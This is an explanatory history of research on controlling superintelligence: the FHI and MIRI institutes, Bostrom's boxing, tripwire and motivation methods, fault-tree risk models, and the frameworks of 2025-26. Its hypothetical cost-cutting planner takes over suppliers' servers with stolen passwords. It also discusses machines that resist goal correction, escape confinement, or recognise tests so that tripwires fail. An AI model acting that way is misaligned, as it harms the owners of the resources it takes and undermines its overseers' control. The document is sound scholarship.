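# How research groups have approached the control of superintelligence

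## The control problem and the first groups to study it

The control problem is the problem of ensuring that a superintelligent machine does what its makers intend and does not cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess computer does not qualify, because it outperforms people only at chess. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), describes such a machine as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

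Research on the control problem began long before anyone could build a superintelligence. Much of the early work came from two small organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Their members shared most of their reasons for worry but agreed less about what to do first.

"Control" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary discussions of regulating a technology. Daniel Dewey, whom FHI hired in 2012 to work on technical safety, explained the distinction in a text that Conn (2015) excerpted in *The Superintelligence Control Problem* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Dewey described a system that takes over physical resources because they help with its task, and leaves people with almost nothing because nobody built it to respect their values. He treated an oppressive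 government using superintelligent machines for violence, and an economy coping badly with their arrival, as separate problems.

Bostrom sorted methods of control into capability control, which limits what a system is able to do (by cutting it off from the internet, say), and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* explains that he put his hope in motivation selection because a superintelligence would probably find ways of acting on the world that the people confining it had not thought of, so no confinement is reliable. The later term "alignment" means giving an AI system goals and dispositions that fit human intentions. This is roughly motivation selection, or about half of what Bostrom meant by control, but "alignment" has become the more common term for much of the control problem. A hostile system can be under control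 without being aligned, for as long as its confinement holds.

### Why the problem looked hard

The case for worry has four steps, and the oldest dates from the 1960s. The mathematician I. J. Good, formerly chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. For example, engineers might write a program slightly better than they are at writing AI programs and have it write its own successor. The successor would do the same, and after some rounds the engineers could no longer follow the work.

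*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, with the proviso that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso is the control problem, and Chalmers stops quoting the sentence just before it. The extract from Bostrom's book on the reading site Bookmate includes it.

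Chalmers split the reasoning into premises that critics could challenge one at a time. The premises are that there will be human-level AI before long, AI above the level of any human soon after that, and superintelligence soon after that. He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, and he qualified all three with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make more intelligent ones. His examples include disasters, disinclination and active prevention, the last of which is what people who oppose building such a machine hope to achieve.

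Of the four steps, this one has drawn perhaps the most detailed criticism. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) objected to the growth it requires. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine takes 7.5 months to double its intelligence, is a thousand times as intelligent before month 18, and reaches infinite intelligence at month 18. Curves of that shape have misled people before. A well-known 1960 model had world population becoming infinite by 2026. Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware only by spending vastly more, while their research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers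 with machines would not solve this, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can speed up without limit and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole algorithm gets at most ten times faster.

These are good objections to an explosion across many orders of magnitude. They are much weaker against the prospect of a machine that is only somewhat better than people at most things, and Thorstad allows that falling productivity may not greatly hinder a short jump beyond present knowledge. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who took the other side, also left the question open, ending a long paper on growth with a section headed "An Open Problem".

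The second step is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that great intelligence need not bring good values with it, so an intelligence explosion might not be welcome. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. His example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. This machine could be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, even though it strikes most people as stupid.

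A natural objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist, a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever other faculty it needs to grasp them or be moved by them. He concedes that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Philosophers have continued to dispute the thesis, and Bostrom's FHI colleague Armstrong defended a narrower version of it in *General Purpose Intelligence*. The thesis is a claim about what is possible. On the separate question of which goals engineers would actually end up giving a machine, Bostrom offers only the judgement that counting sand is easier to program than human values are.

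The third step, instrumental convergence, is meant to show why even a machine that only counts sand might be dangerous. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue them. Bostrom, building on papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using more resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking had no downside for the machine and it had no better use for the resources, it would never have a reason to stop.

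Bostrom's paper qualifies its argument. An agent might change its own goals on purpose, for instance so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. An agent among rivals of similar power may find expansion not worthwhile, though Bostrom admits that the strategic reasoning in that case is not fully understood. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI better known for his work on nanotechnology, raised a deeper objection in 2019. He argued that much useful work needs no agent with goals of its own, and that companies would more likely build a range of separate AI services. If he is right, the second and third steps may be sound but describe a kind of machine that nobody needs to build.

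Together, these claims suggest a fourth, that people might not be able to correct a first failure. Engineers usually learn from failures, as when a bridge falls and the next one is built better. But a machine with the wrong final goal has reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people while that yields the most digits, but if it ever expected more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its makers would have seen only good conduct until then, and afterwards they might have no power left to repair anything.

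This step depends on the other three, so any weakness in them weakens it too. It requires a machine strong enough to defeat everyone else, which is far more plausible after a sudden explosion than after slow growth. If Thorstad is right about growth, people would probably see weaker systems fail first, in ways they could survive and study. The step also assumes that nobody has found a way to build a machine that accepts correction. Researchers at the two institutes later worked together on how to build one.

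### The two institutes

MIRI, the older of the two, originally set out to build the kind of AI it now warns against. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings for the years up to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". An early announcement, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, said the institute planned to design, develop and teach a "seed AI", a program that could rewrite and improve itself and would become the first AI to exceed human intelligence.

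The founders were in a hurry because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, roughly the opposite of the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky looked into the question and decided he had been wrong, and MIRI dates its turn towards safety to about 2003. But the change was gradual. The early announcement already listed Friendly AI, meaning goal systems that make a machine benevolent, among the institute's subjects, and the institute kept its stated purpose of building such a machine for about three years after Yudkowsky changed his mind.

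FHI had a university's backing and a much wider brief. Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a three-year project, with money from the technology writer James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest history, though Sandberg was an insider and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. On its first website, FHI said it hoped to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". But the early staff worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because a European Union grant paid for it. They had long talked about the danger from AI, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research.

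Both groups were small. For its first few years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. It peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic and closed in April 2024. MIRI relied on donations. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI took its present name in 2013, the year it made mathematical research its priority, and had received over $14.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy by July 2022. Open Philanthropy gave FHI more than that in a single grant in 2018.

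Staff at the two institutes knew each other well. In 2006 FHI helped start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, which led to LessWrong, the online forum where many of MIRI's supporters gathered. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risk in 2008, and in his 2012 paper Bostrom quoted him on the habit of attributing human motives to alien minds. Staff from both institutes met in Oxford in December 2012 to discuss their plans. Their clearest joint product is a 2015 paper on corrigibility. A corrigible AI system lets its makers correct it or switch it off without resistance. Armstrong wrote the paper with Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI.

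Chalmers observed in 2010 that most discussion of the intelligence explosion had taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. FHI's place at Oxford gave it an academic standing that the Singularity Institute lacked, but Sandberg recalls that its researchers had to spend time on less relevant topics to pay the bills and to produce work that other academics would recognise as papers.

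### From a chapter to a book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He planned one chapter on AI, but it soon began "getting out of hand", as Sandberg put it, because the dangers from self-improving systems were a larger subject than Bostrom had expected. The chapter became a research project that involved others at the institute. A study group reviewed the drafts and wrote its own papers. FHI hired Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012. An early manuscript circulated among guests at a conference in Oxford in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke.

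The book was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* and became a bestseller. It combined the separate steps into a single argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map, reconstructs the book as claiming that there is a serious possibility of superintelligence being created within this century, since several technical routes lead there, and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. Neither claim gives a specific date, and nobody could test either in 2014.

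The book also shows how hard it is to get from such a case to a plan. Bostrom sets out an argument against what looks like the obvious response to a dangerous machine, slowing its development. He argues that society will prepare seriously only once a large effort to build the machine is under way, and that an early effort will take longer because its technology is poorer, which leaves more years for preparation. A reader can accept every step and still not know whether to speed the work up or slow it down.

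### What should come first

The people who took up the control problem did not think superintelligence was close. Chalmers would have been surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades of 2010, and Dewey in 2015 thought superintelligence quite unlikely in the next few decades. They therefore had to decide what to do first about a machine that did not yet exist.

Bostrom and others at FHI said that people should first work out how superintelligence might arrive, since one overlooked fact could turn a helpful action into a harmful one. From 2013, MIRI wanted to start with mathematics, by stating parts of the problem precisely enough to prove something about them. Field-builders would first recruit people, hold meetings and find money, so that a research community exists to do the rest. Others would start with existing AI systems and apply what they learn to stronger ones. A fifth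 view, which MIRI has held since 2023, is that nobody should build superintelligence until people understand far better how to make it safe.

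## How researchers have divided up the problem

Researchers disagreed about where to start, and between 2014 and 2017 several of them proposed ways to divide up the problem. Their divisions differ partly because they had different purposes and readers. Bostrom wanted to compare ways of keeping control of a machine. Others wrote for newcomers to the field, for researchers who might apply for grants, or for risk analysts. Since 2025, companies and international panels have proposed divisions of their own.

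A hypothetical case makes these ways of dividing up the problem easier to compare. A firm gives a superhuman planning system access to its accounts and correspondence and tells it to cut costs. The system could find more savings with more computing power, so it uses passwords from old emails to take over spare capacity on the suppliers' servers. Nobody had intended or forbidden this.

### Limiting abilities or shaping motives

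Bostrom started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone who hires another person to do a job cannot be sure of getting what they wanted. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, he saw two such problems in building a superintelligence, one between the project's sponsor and its developers and another between the developers and the machine. At a firm building such a machine, for example, the shareholders might worry that the managers are careless, while the managers worry about the machine. Watching the machine is not enough, since it might behave well only until it no longer has to.

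Bostrom divides solutions to the developers' problem into capability control and motivation selection, with four methods in each. The definitions below follow *Superintelligence 13*, *Superintelligence 14* and the EA Forum's entry *Motivation selection method*. The examples are invented.

| Method | What the makers do | Example with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability control** | | |
| Boxing | Keep contact between the machine and the outside world to a minimum | The planner runs on an isolated computer and prints proposals for managers to read |
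| Incentive methods | Arrange the machine's surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goals | The planner earns a reward only for savings that an auditor approves |
| Stunting | Limit the machine's abilities or its information | The planner sees invoices but no emails |
| Tripwires | Test the machine without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a line | The firm plants a fake password and switches the planner off if it uses it |
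| **Motivation selection** | | |
| Direct specification | Write down the goals or rules | "Cut costs, and never use other people's property" |
| Domesticity | Give the machine goals that limit how much of the world it wants to interfere with | The planner wants only to answer questions about the firm's own spending |
| Indirect normativity | Specify a way of working out what people value, instead of the values themselves | The planner aims at what the owners would want if they had thought it through |
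| Augmentation | Start with a creature whose motives are already good and make it more intelligent | The firm enhances the mind of an honest accountant |

Most capability controls have an obvious weakness. A boxed planner is useless unless it can pass its proposals to somebody. A stunted planner may be too weak to save the firm any money, and a strong one may infer a lot from the little it can see. Capability control also mostly delays the problem rather than solving it, because a firm that boxes its own planner does nothing about a less careful rival. *Superintelligence 13* raises this last objection but partly withdraws it, since a constrained machine might be almost as useful as a free one with good goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable position.

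The reviewer Brian Clegg thought that Bostrom had made containment look too hard. He said people can pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That would work while the planner ran only in the firm's own building. Once it has copied itself to the suppliers' servers, somebody has to find all the copies first. According to a commentary on the book, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, the makers must apply either kind of control before their machine becomes superintelligent.

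Incentive methods don't fit neatly into either family, because they change neither what the planner can do nor what it wants. As one member of the reading group pointed out, they change which actions benefit it. The strangest of these methods is anthropic capture, in which a machine that suspects it is in a simulation behaves well in case the simulators reward good behavior.

The more serious gap is that all eight methods are things developers do to a machine, which leaves out suppliers, rival firms and the government. A political scientist in the reading group complained that the discussion was full of "we" and "us", as though every developer would be equally careful, when rogue states can hire engineers too.

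### Society's part, and the research still to do

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts proposals into social measures, external constraints and internal constraints. Sotala and Yampolskiy define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a machine that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. They wrote the survey before Bostrom's book came out, as a map of the field for "newcomers and veterans alike". Social measures range from ignoring the issue, through regulation, to a complete ban. External constraints restrict a machine from outside, and internal constraints are features of its design that make it safe. For the planner, a law might require the firm to get a licence, the firm might box the planner, or engineers might build a planner that does not try to take over other people's servers.

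The survey also describes a slower route to disaster that requires no break-in. The firm lets the planner choose suppliers, then negotiate contracts, then run the payroll, because each step saves money. After some years, nobody at the firm could do the work without it. The planner now has resources nobody meant it to have, although its managers handed them all over. Regulation might help more than a box, which is little help here because the managers keep opening it for good commercial reasons.

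For the medium term, the proposals Sotala and Yampolskiy found most promising were regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, "oracles" that only answer questions, and deliberate weaknesses in a machine's motivation. For the long term, they preferred machines that learn human values and machines with human-like minds. So they wanted external limits for a while and good motives eventually, which is close to Bostrom's view. Their division of proposals into three groups does not determine how many of these measures people would need at once.

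Dewey's map from the same year sorts research instead of remedies. The text that Conn excerpted is called *Three Areas of Research on the Superintelligence Control Problem*, and Dewey wrote it to help students get into the subject. His areas were technical foresight, strategy and system design:

- Technical foresight means working out the likely properties of superintelligent machines as precisely as possible. A researcher might try to prove when a system that minimises costs gains by taking servers.
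- Strategy is the study of how society can best reduce the risk. A strategist might consider whether governments should let firms run such planners at all, and who could stop them.
- System design covers building reliable machines, or ways to contain unreliable ones. A designer would try to build a planner that leaves the servers alone.

Dewey expected results in one area to help the others. Designers would learn from foresight work what to aim for, and policymakers would learn from design work which options were feasible. He also thought that careful foresight work might attract people who demand a lot of rigour, while strategy might attract those who cared about the risk but saw no way to reduce it. Design would be especially valuable if superintelligence arrived surprisingly early. His map is useful for spotting areas where nobody is working, but much less useful for choosing a remedy,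 because nearly all of Bostrom's eight methods fall under system design.

### Four questions from engineering

The Future of Life Institute wrote its 2015 research priorities, which it circulated around a conference in Puerto Rico that January, for AI researchers at large. A longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, was meant partly for people who might apply for the institute's grants. It draws on Dewey's work and on MIRI's technical agenda, but its main categories would look familiar to any engineer:

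- **Verification** is proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- **Validity** is making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour. ("Did I build the right system?")
- **Security** is preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- **Control** is keeping people able to direct the system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?")

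The planner shows why verification and validity need separate names. Suppose the firm's specification requires the planner to lower total costs without breaking any contract, and engineers correctly prove that it will. The planner still takes the servers, because no contract mentioned them. Verification has succeeded, but validity has failed because the specification is flawed, and further proofs would not fix it. Control concerns whether the managers can then make the planner give the servers back.

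Researchers could begin on these questions with tools they already had. The companion document cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which engineers have checked mathematically against a formal specification. But proofs about ordinary software assume a known and fixed machine, while a planner operating in an economy faces conditions its designers only partly know. The document suggests, as one option, proving the weaker claim that a system acts correctly given the information it has.

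These categories do not match Bostrom's. The document's long-term section puts tripwires and methods of containing the machine under security, which therefore covers protecting against the machine as well as protecting it. It puts domesticity under control, next to corrigibility. One advantage of these categories is that a self-driving car can fail at validity too, so people can learn something about the problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. The drawback is that "can I fix it?" sounds like routine maintenance, while the hard case is a machine that has reasons to prevent the repair.

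### A tree of ways to fail

None of these maps can be used to calculate a risk. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) tried to work towards such a calculation with a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers also use for nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts from one bad outcome and branches downwards into the ways it could happen. An AND gate means that all the events directly below it must happen to cause the event above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

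The outcome at the top is a global catastrophe caused by a machine that has improved itself into a superintelligence. It requires six conditions to hold together, so they meet in an AND gate. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because rigorous estimates would have needed much more research. The numbers here are invented, purely to show the arithmetic:

| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
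| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | 0.8 |
| Someone builds the system that starts the process | 0.5 |
| Containment fails | 0.3 |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | 0.5 |
| The machine does not make its own goals safe | 0.9 |
| Nothing deters it from acting unsafely | 0.9 |

An AND gate multiplies. The chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 5%.

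The figure of 0.3 for containment comes from lower in the tree. A box for a superintelligence can fail because the firm never used one (say 0.2) or because the planner gets out (say 0.5). These two failures feed an OR gate, so their combined probability is one minus the chance that neither happens: 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. Separately, there is a chance, say 0.5, that nothing stops the planner from improving itself into a superintelligence. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 gives 0.3.

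Barrett and Baum describe containment failure inconsistently. They first say that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the box fails, then restate this as a machine becoming superintelligent *and* not being contained. The restatement makes more sense, because a planner that becomes superintelligent inside a box that holds has not gained power over anyone. With "and", the probability of failure is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With "or", it would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from about 5% to about 13%.

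Barrett and Baum deliberately left some other gates undecided and labelled them "AND/OR?". For example, engineers can try to make the planner's goals safe before it starts improving itself, or while it does so. Suppose each attempt has a 0.7 chance of failing. If one success is enough to make the goals safe, both attempts have to fail for the goals to be unsafe, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7, or roughly the 0.5 in the table. If both attempts have to succeed, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, so the chance is 1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91, and the total rises from about 5% to about 9%. Nobody knew which reading was right, so Barrett and Baum suggested running the model under each and perhaps giving each its own probability.

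Each number being multiplied must be the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. A planner clever enough to get out of its box is probably also good at hiding its goals from the people trying to make such planners safe. If that raises those people's chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.8, the total rises from about 5% to about 8%. Someone who estimates each probability separately, picturing a planner of ordinary ability every time, will get a total that is too low, and splitting the story into more conditions makes the error worse.

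The tree is more convincing as a checklist. It separates several ways that work on safe goals can fail: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, engineers implement it badly, or an adversary interferes. The last three resemble failures of validity, verification and security. The tree also shows where each remedy might help, with many of the remedies drawn from Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. Review boards, for instance, could stop a firm from building the planner or require the firm to use a box.

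Barrett and Baum's model leaves out a planner that only takes some servers, because it counts only worldwide catastrophes that follow from self-improvement. For the purposes of the model, they also assume that losing control to a machine is not a catastrophe in itself, so a planner that took over the world and ran it kindly would not count either.

The categories in these maps are also loose. Sotala and Yampolskiy treat an oracle as a matter of internal design, while Barrett and Baum treat it as a form of confinement. *Superintelligence 14* lists it under domesticity, which is a kind of motivation selection. All three descriptions are reasonable, since a machine might only answer questions because it has no other goals or because it is unable to do anything else, but someone relying on an oracle would need to know which reason applies.

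### The maps of 2025 and 2026

Newer classifications have to cover AI systems that companies already sell. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's classification, which groups severe risks by who, if anyone, has bad intentions, because that affects the remedy. In misuse, the user has bad intentions. In misalignment, the AI system does something that it knows its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not realise that it is causing harm. Structural risks come from many people, organisations or systems acting together, with no single one at fault.

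The planner could fall under any of these categories. If a manager told it to break into the servers, this is misuse. If it knew that its developers would object, it is misaligned, and if it thought the servers belonged to the firm, it made a mistake. If every firm in the industry runs such a planner and together they leave no computing power for hospitals, the risk is structural. Telling misalignment from a mistake requires finding out what the planner knew, which may be very difficult. The paper uses "know" broadly, to include even a bias that a model has learned as a sort of instinct. This widens the category of misalignment without making the planner's knowledge easier to observe.

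Bostrom's two families appear in Shah and colleagues' paper as two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the intended goals. In case that fails, they also treat it as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Boxing becomes sandboxing, and stunting becomes the removal of dangerous abilities, although Shah and colleagues discuss removal mainly as a way to stop human misuse and admit that it has "remained elusive technically". Shah and colleagues also aim for a modest form of indirect normativity, in which models receive feedback as good as a human overseer would give after understanding all of a model's reasons and reflecting without limit. They propose to approach this by having copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work. The writer Joe Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* keeps the old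 division too, treating an AI system's motivations separately from the options open to it.

Shah and colleagues propose safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, in place of a fault tree. They describe four kinds for misalignment. The firm could argue that the planner cannot break into a server, that supervisors would catch an attempt in time, that training gave the planner the intended goal, or that engineers understand how it works well enough to rule out a break-in. The researchers warn that the argument from inability may soon stop working and that the argument from understanding is still far off.

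The paper's scope is narrower than Bostrom's. It covers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later. It mentions agent foundations, the name MIRI later gave its mathematical research, as a longer-term bet.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to the 2015 engineering questions. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 researchers and officials met to agree on priorities. It divides research into risk assessment, development and control. Its glossary still defines verification and validation by the two questions of 2015, but "control" now means monitoring a system after it is built and intervening where necessary. A method for giving the planner better goals would come under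 development, although Bostrom would have called it a solution to the control problem.

A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) moves societal resilience from a subsection of control to a fourth area of its own, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. In the planner's case, resilience would mean that the suppliers notice the intrusion, report it and recover. The change brings back part of Sotala and Yampolskiy's social category. Tripwires now look less dependable, because they require that the machine not know about the test. The new edition describes how Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that one of Anthropic's Claude models remarked on being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment.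 Loss of control is now one of seven policy areas in the document, alongside others such as child safety and cyberattacks.

Control of superintelligence has an even smaller place in the classification written for governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. The planner's raid on the servers would count as a malfunction. Job losses from its legal savings would be a systemic risk, a category that Bostrom's classification does not include. The report is a guide to the evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations.

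Strategy, the second of Dewey's areas, gets the least coverage in the new technical maps. Both editions of the Singapore document exclude policy research. Shah and colleagues also leave out governance, though they call it "equally if not more important" than the technical work they describe.

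## Who works on the problem: people, money and institutions

By one count, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, compared with about 400 in 2022. Most of them studied existing AI systems or worked on policy, and hardly any did the kind of mathematics that MIRI made its priority in 2013. These totals are rough because people disagree about who belongs in the field, and a different definition can give a number several times larger.

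### Projects that aim at general AI

One early count covered the people trying to build AGI rather than those worried about it. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2016 that developers are less likely to cooperate on safety when there are more of them, so the number of AGI projects may affect the danger.

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) looked for every active AGI project in the world and found 45, in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries. Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank.

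Nearly all of this apparent 60% growth came from better searching. For the second survey, the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and they followed up suggestions from readers of the first. Using these methods to look back at 2017, they found 70 projects active that year, not 45. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020 and 13 had stopped, while 15 others had appeared.

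Fitzgerald and colleagues relied on published material, mostly in English. They treated a project as active if it had published any update in the previous three years, even if it had since disbanded. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, unless a group said it was trying to build AGI, because there was too much deep learning research to review project by project. DeepMind and OpenAI had both stated this aim and were among the four largest projects. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate brains. The largest projects had more than a hundred times the staff of the smallest, but each counts as one of the 72, so the total is a poor guide to how many groups had a serious chance of success.

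About half of the 72 projects were in private companies. Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project. Most of the projects did nothing visible about safety, and some openly dismissed the concern. Those that engaged with it were often companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity, while academic projects mostly ignored it. The researchers counted a project as engaged even if it merely said that it supported other people's safety work, which favors companies that talk about safety. They counted silence as no engagement, so they would have missed any project that worked on safety privately.

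### The people who work on safety

The online post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated that the field had about 300 people in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy, in 2022. In September 2025, its author estimated about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. These figures are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. For the second estimate, the author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety.

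The 2025 list gives each technical organisation one main subject, so it allows only a rough comparison of approaches. Organisations that mainly do interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained model, had about 120 people. That figure counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers. Organisations that mainly test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour had 100 people, half of them at the British government's AI Security Institute. Agent foundations had eight people, at three small organisations. The list shows MIRI's research group as having closed in 2024 and counts five people at MIRI under advocacy.

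A much larger number comes from published papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of their safety or ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant. Of the 20,690 people who wrote these papers, 9,634 had work that matched only safety keywords.

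| Date | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Active AGI projects, as first counted | 45 |
| 2017 | Active AGI projects, as recounted in 2020 | 70 |
| 2020 | Active AGI projects | 72 |
| 2022 | Full-time equivalents at AI safety organisations | About 300 technical and 100 other |
| 2025 | Full-time equivalents at AI safety organisations | About 600 technical and 500 other |
| 2022 | Researchers on Google Scholar with the label "AI governance" | 45 |
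| 2025 | Researchers on Google Scholar with the label "AI governance" | Over 300 |
| 2020–2025 | Authors of conference papers that matched only safety keywords | 9,634 |
| 2020–2025 | Those authors with at least two papers in the collection | 1,233 |

The number of authors is about fifteen times the number of technical staff in 2025, mainly because the two counts measure different things. A student who helped with one safety paper in 2021 and then changed subjects is among the 9,634 authors but would not be among the 600 technical staff.

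People also disagree about what AI safety is. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Someone who studies racial bias in hiring software would then be a safety researcher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers and organisations often talk about the field in ways that conflict with this definition.

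The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge shows how hard it is to count the people working on the problem. In the discussion of the 2022 count, someone found 21 research fellows there but suggested counting five, since many of them also worked elsewhere. The 2025 list gave the centre 25 people. A member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI, which would make about six. Counts can also be too low. The list had ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a researcher thought 18 was closer. He also pointed out that Chinese groups were missing and that many academics work on safety outside organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations.

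Company staff are especially hard to count because outsiders have to guess at the numbers, and it isn't obvious whether an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing safety research or finishing a product. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, about 90 out of 620. The list of other organisations includes staff at OpenAI and DeepMind but nobody at Anthropic.

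Researchers choose their own labels on Google Scholar, so some of the rise from 45 to over 300 may come from people who already did this work and later adopted the newly popular name for it.

Double counting is a smaller problem. AI Watch, a database of people in the field, gives Jaan Tallinn four affiliations, including MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, so adding up the organisations' own lists of people could count him several times. The 2025 list also has two rows for Apart Research, one with ten people and the other with forty.

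The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. The estimate for non-technical work rose fivefold in three years, but organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the 489 people on the 2025 list, nearly three times the whole 2022 estimate. Some of those organisations surely grew, but much of the increase probably comes from a broader list, as it did in GCRI's surveys. The technical figures are more consistent. The rise from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of about 26% a year, close to the 21% a year since 2010 implied by the 2025 data.

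### FHI's money and staff

FHI had too little money for its first decade and later had more than it could spend. According to Sandberg, the Oxford school that James Martin funded provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million by 2014, the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private individuals gave about £760,000 before 2016. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who all rely on the same few catastrophe models might get into trouble together.

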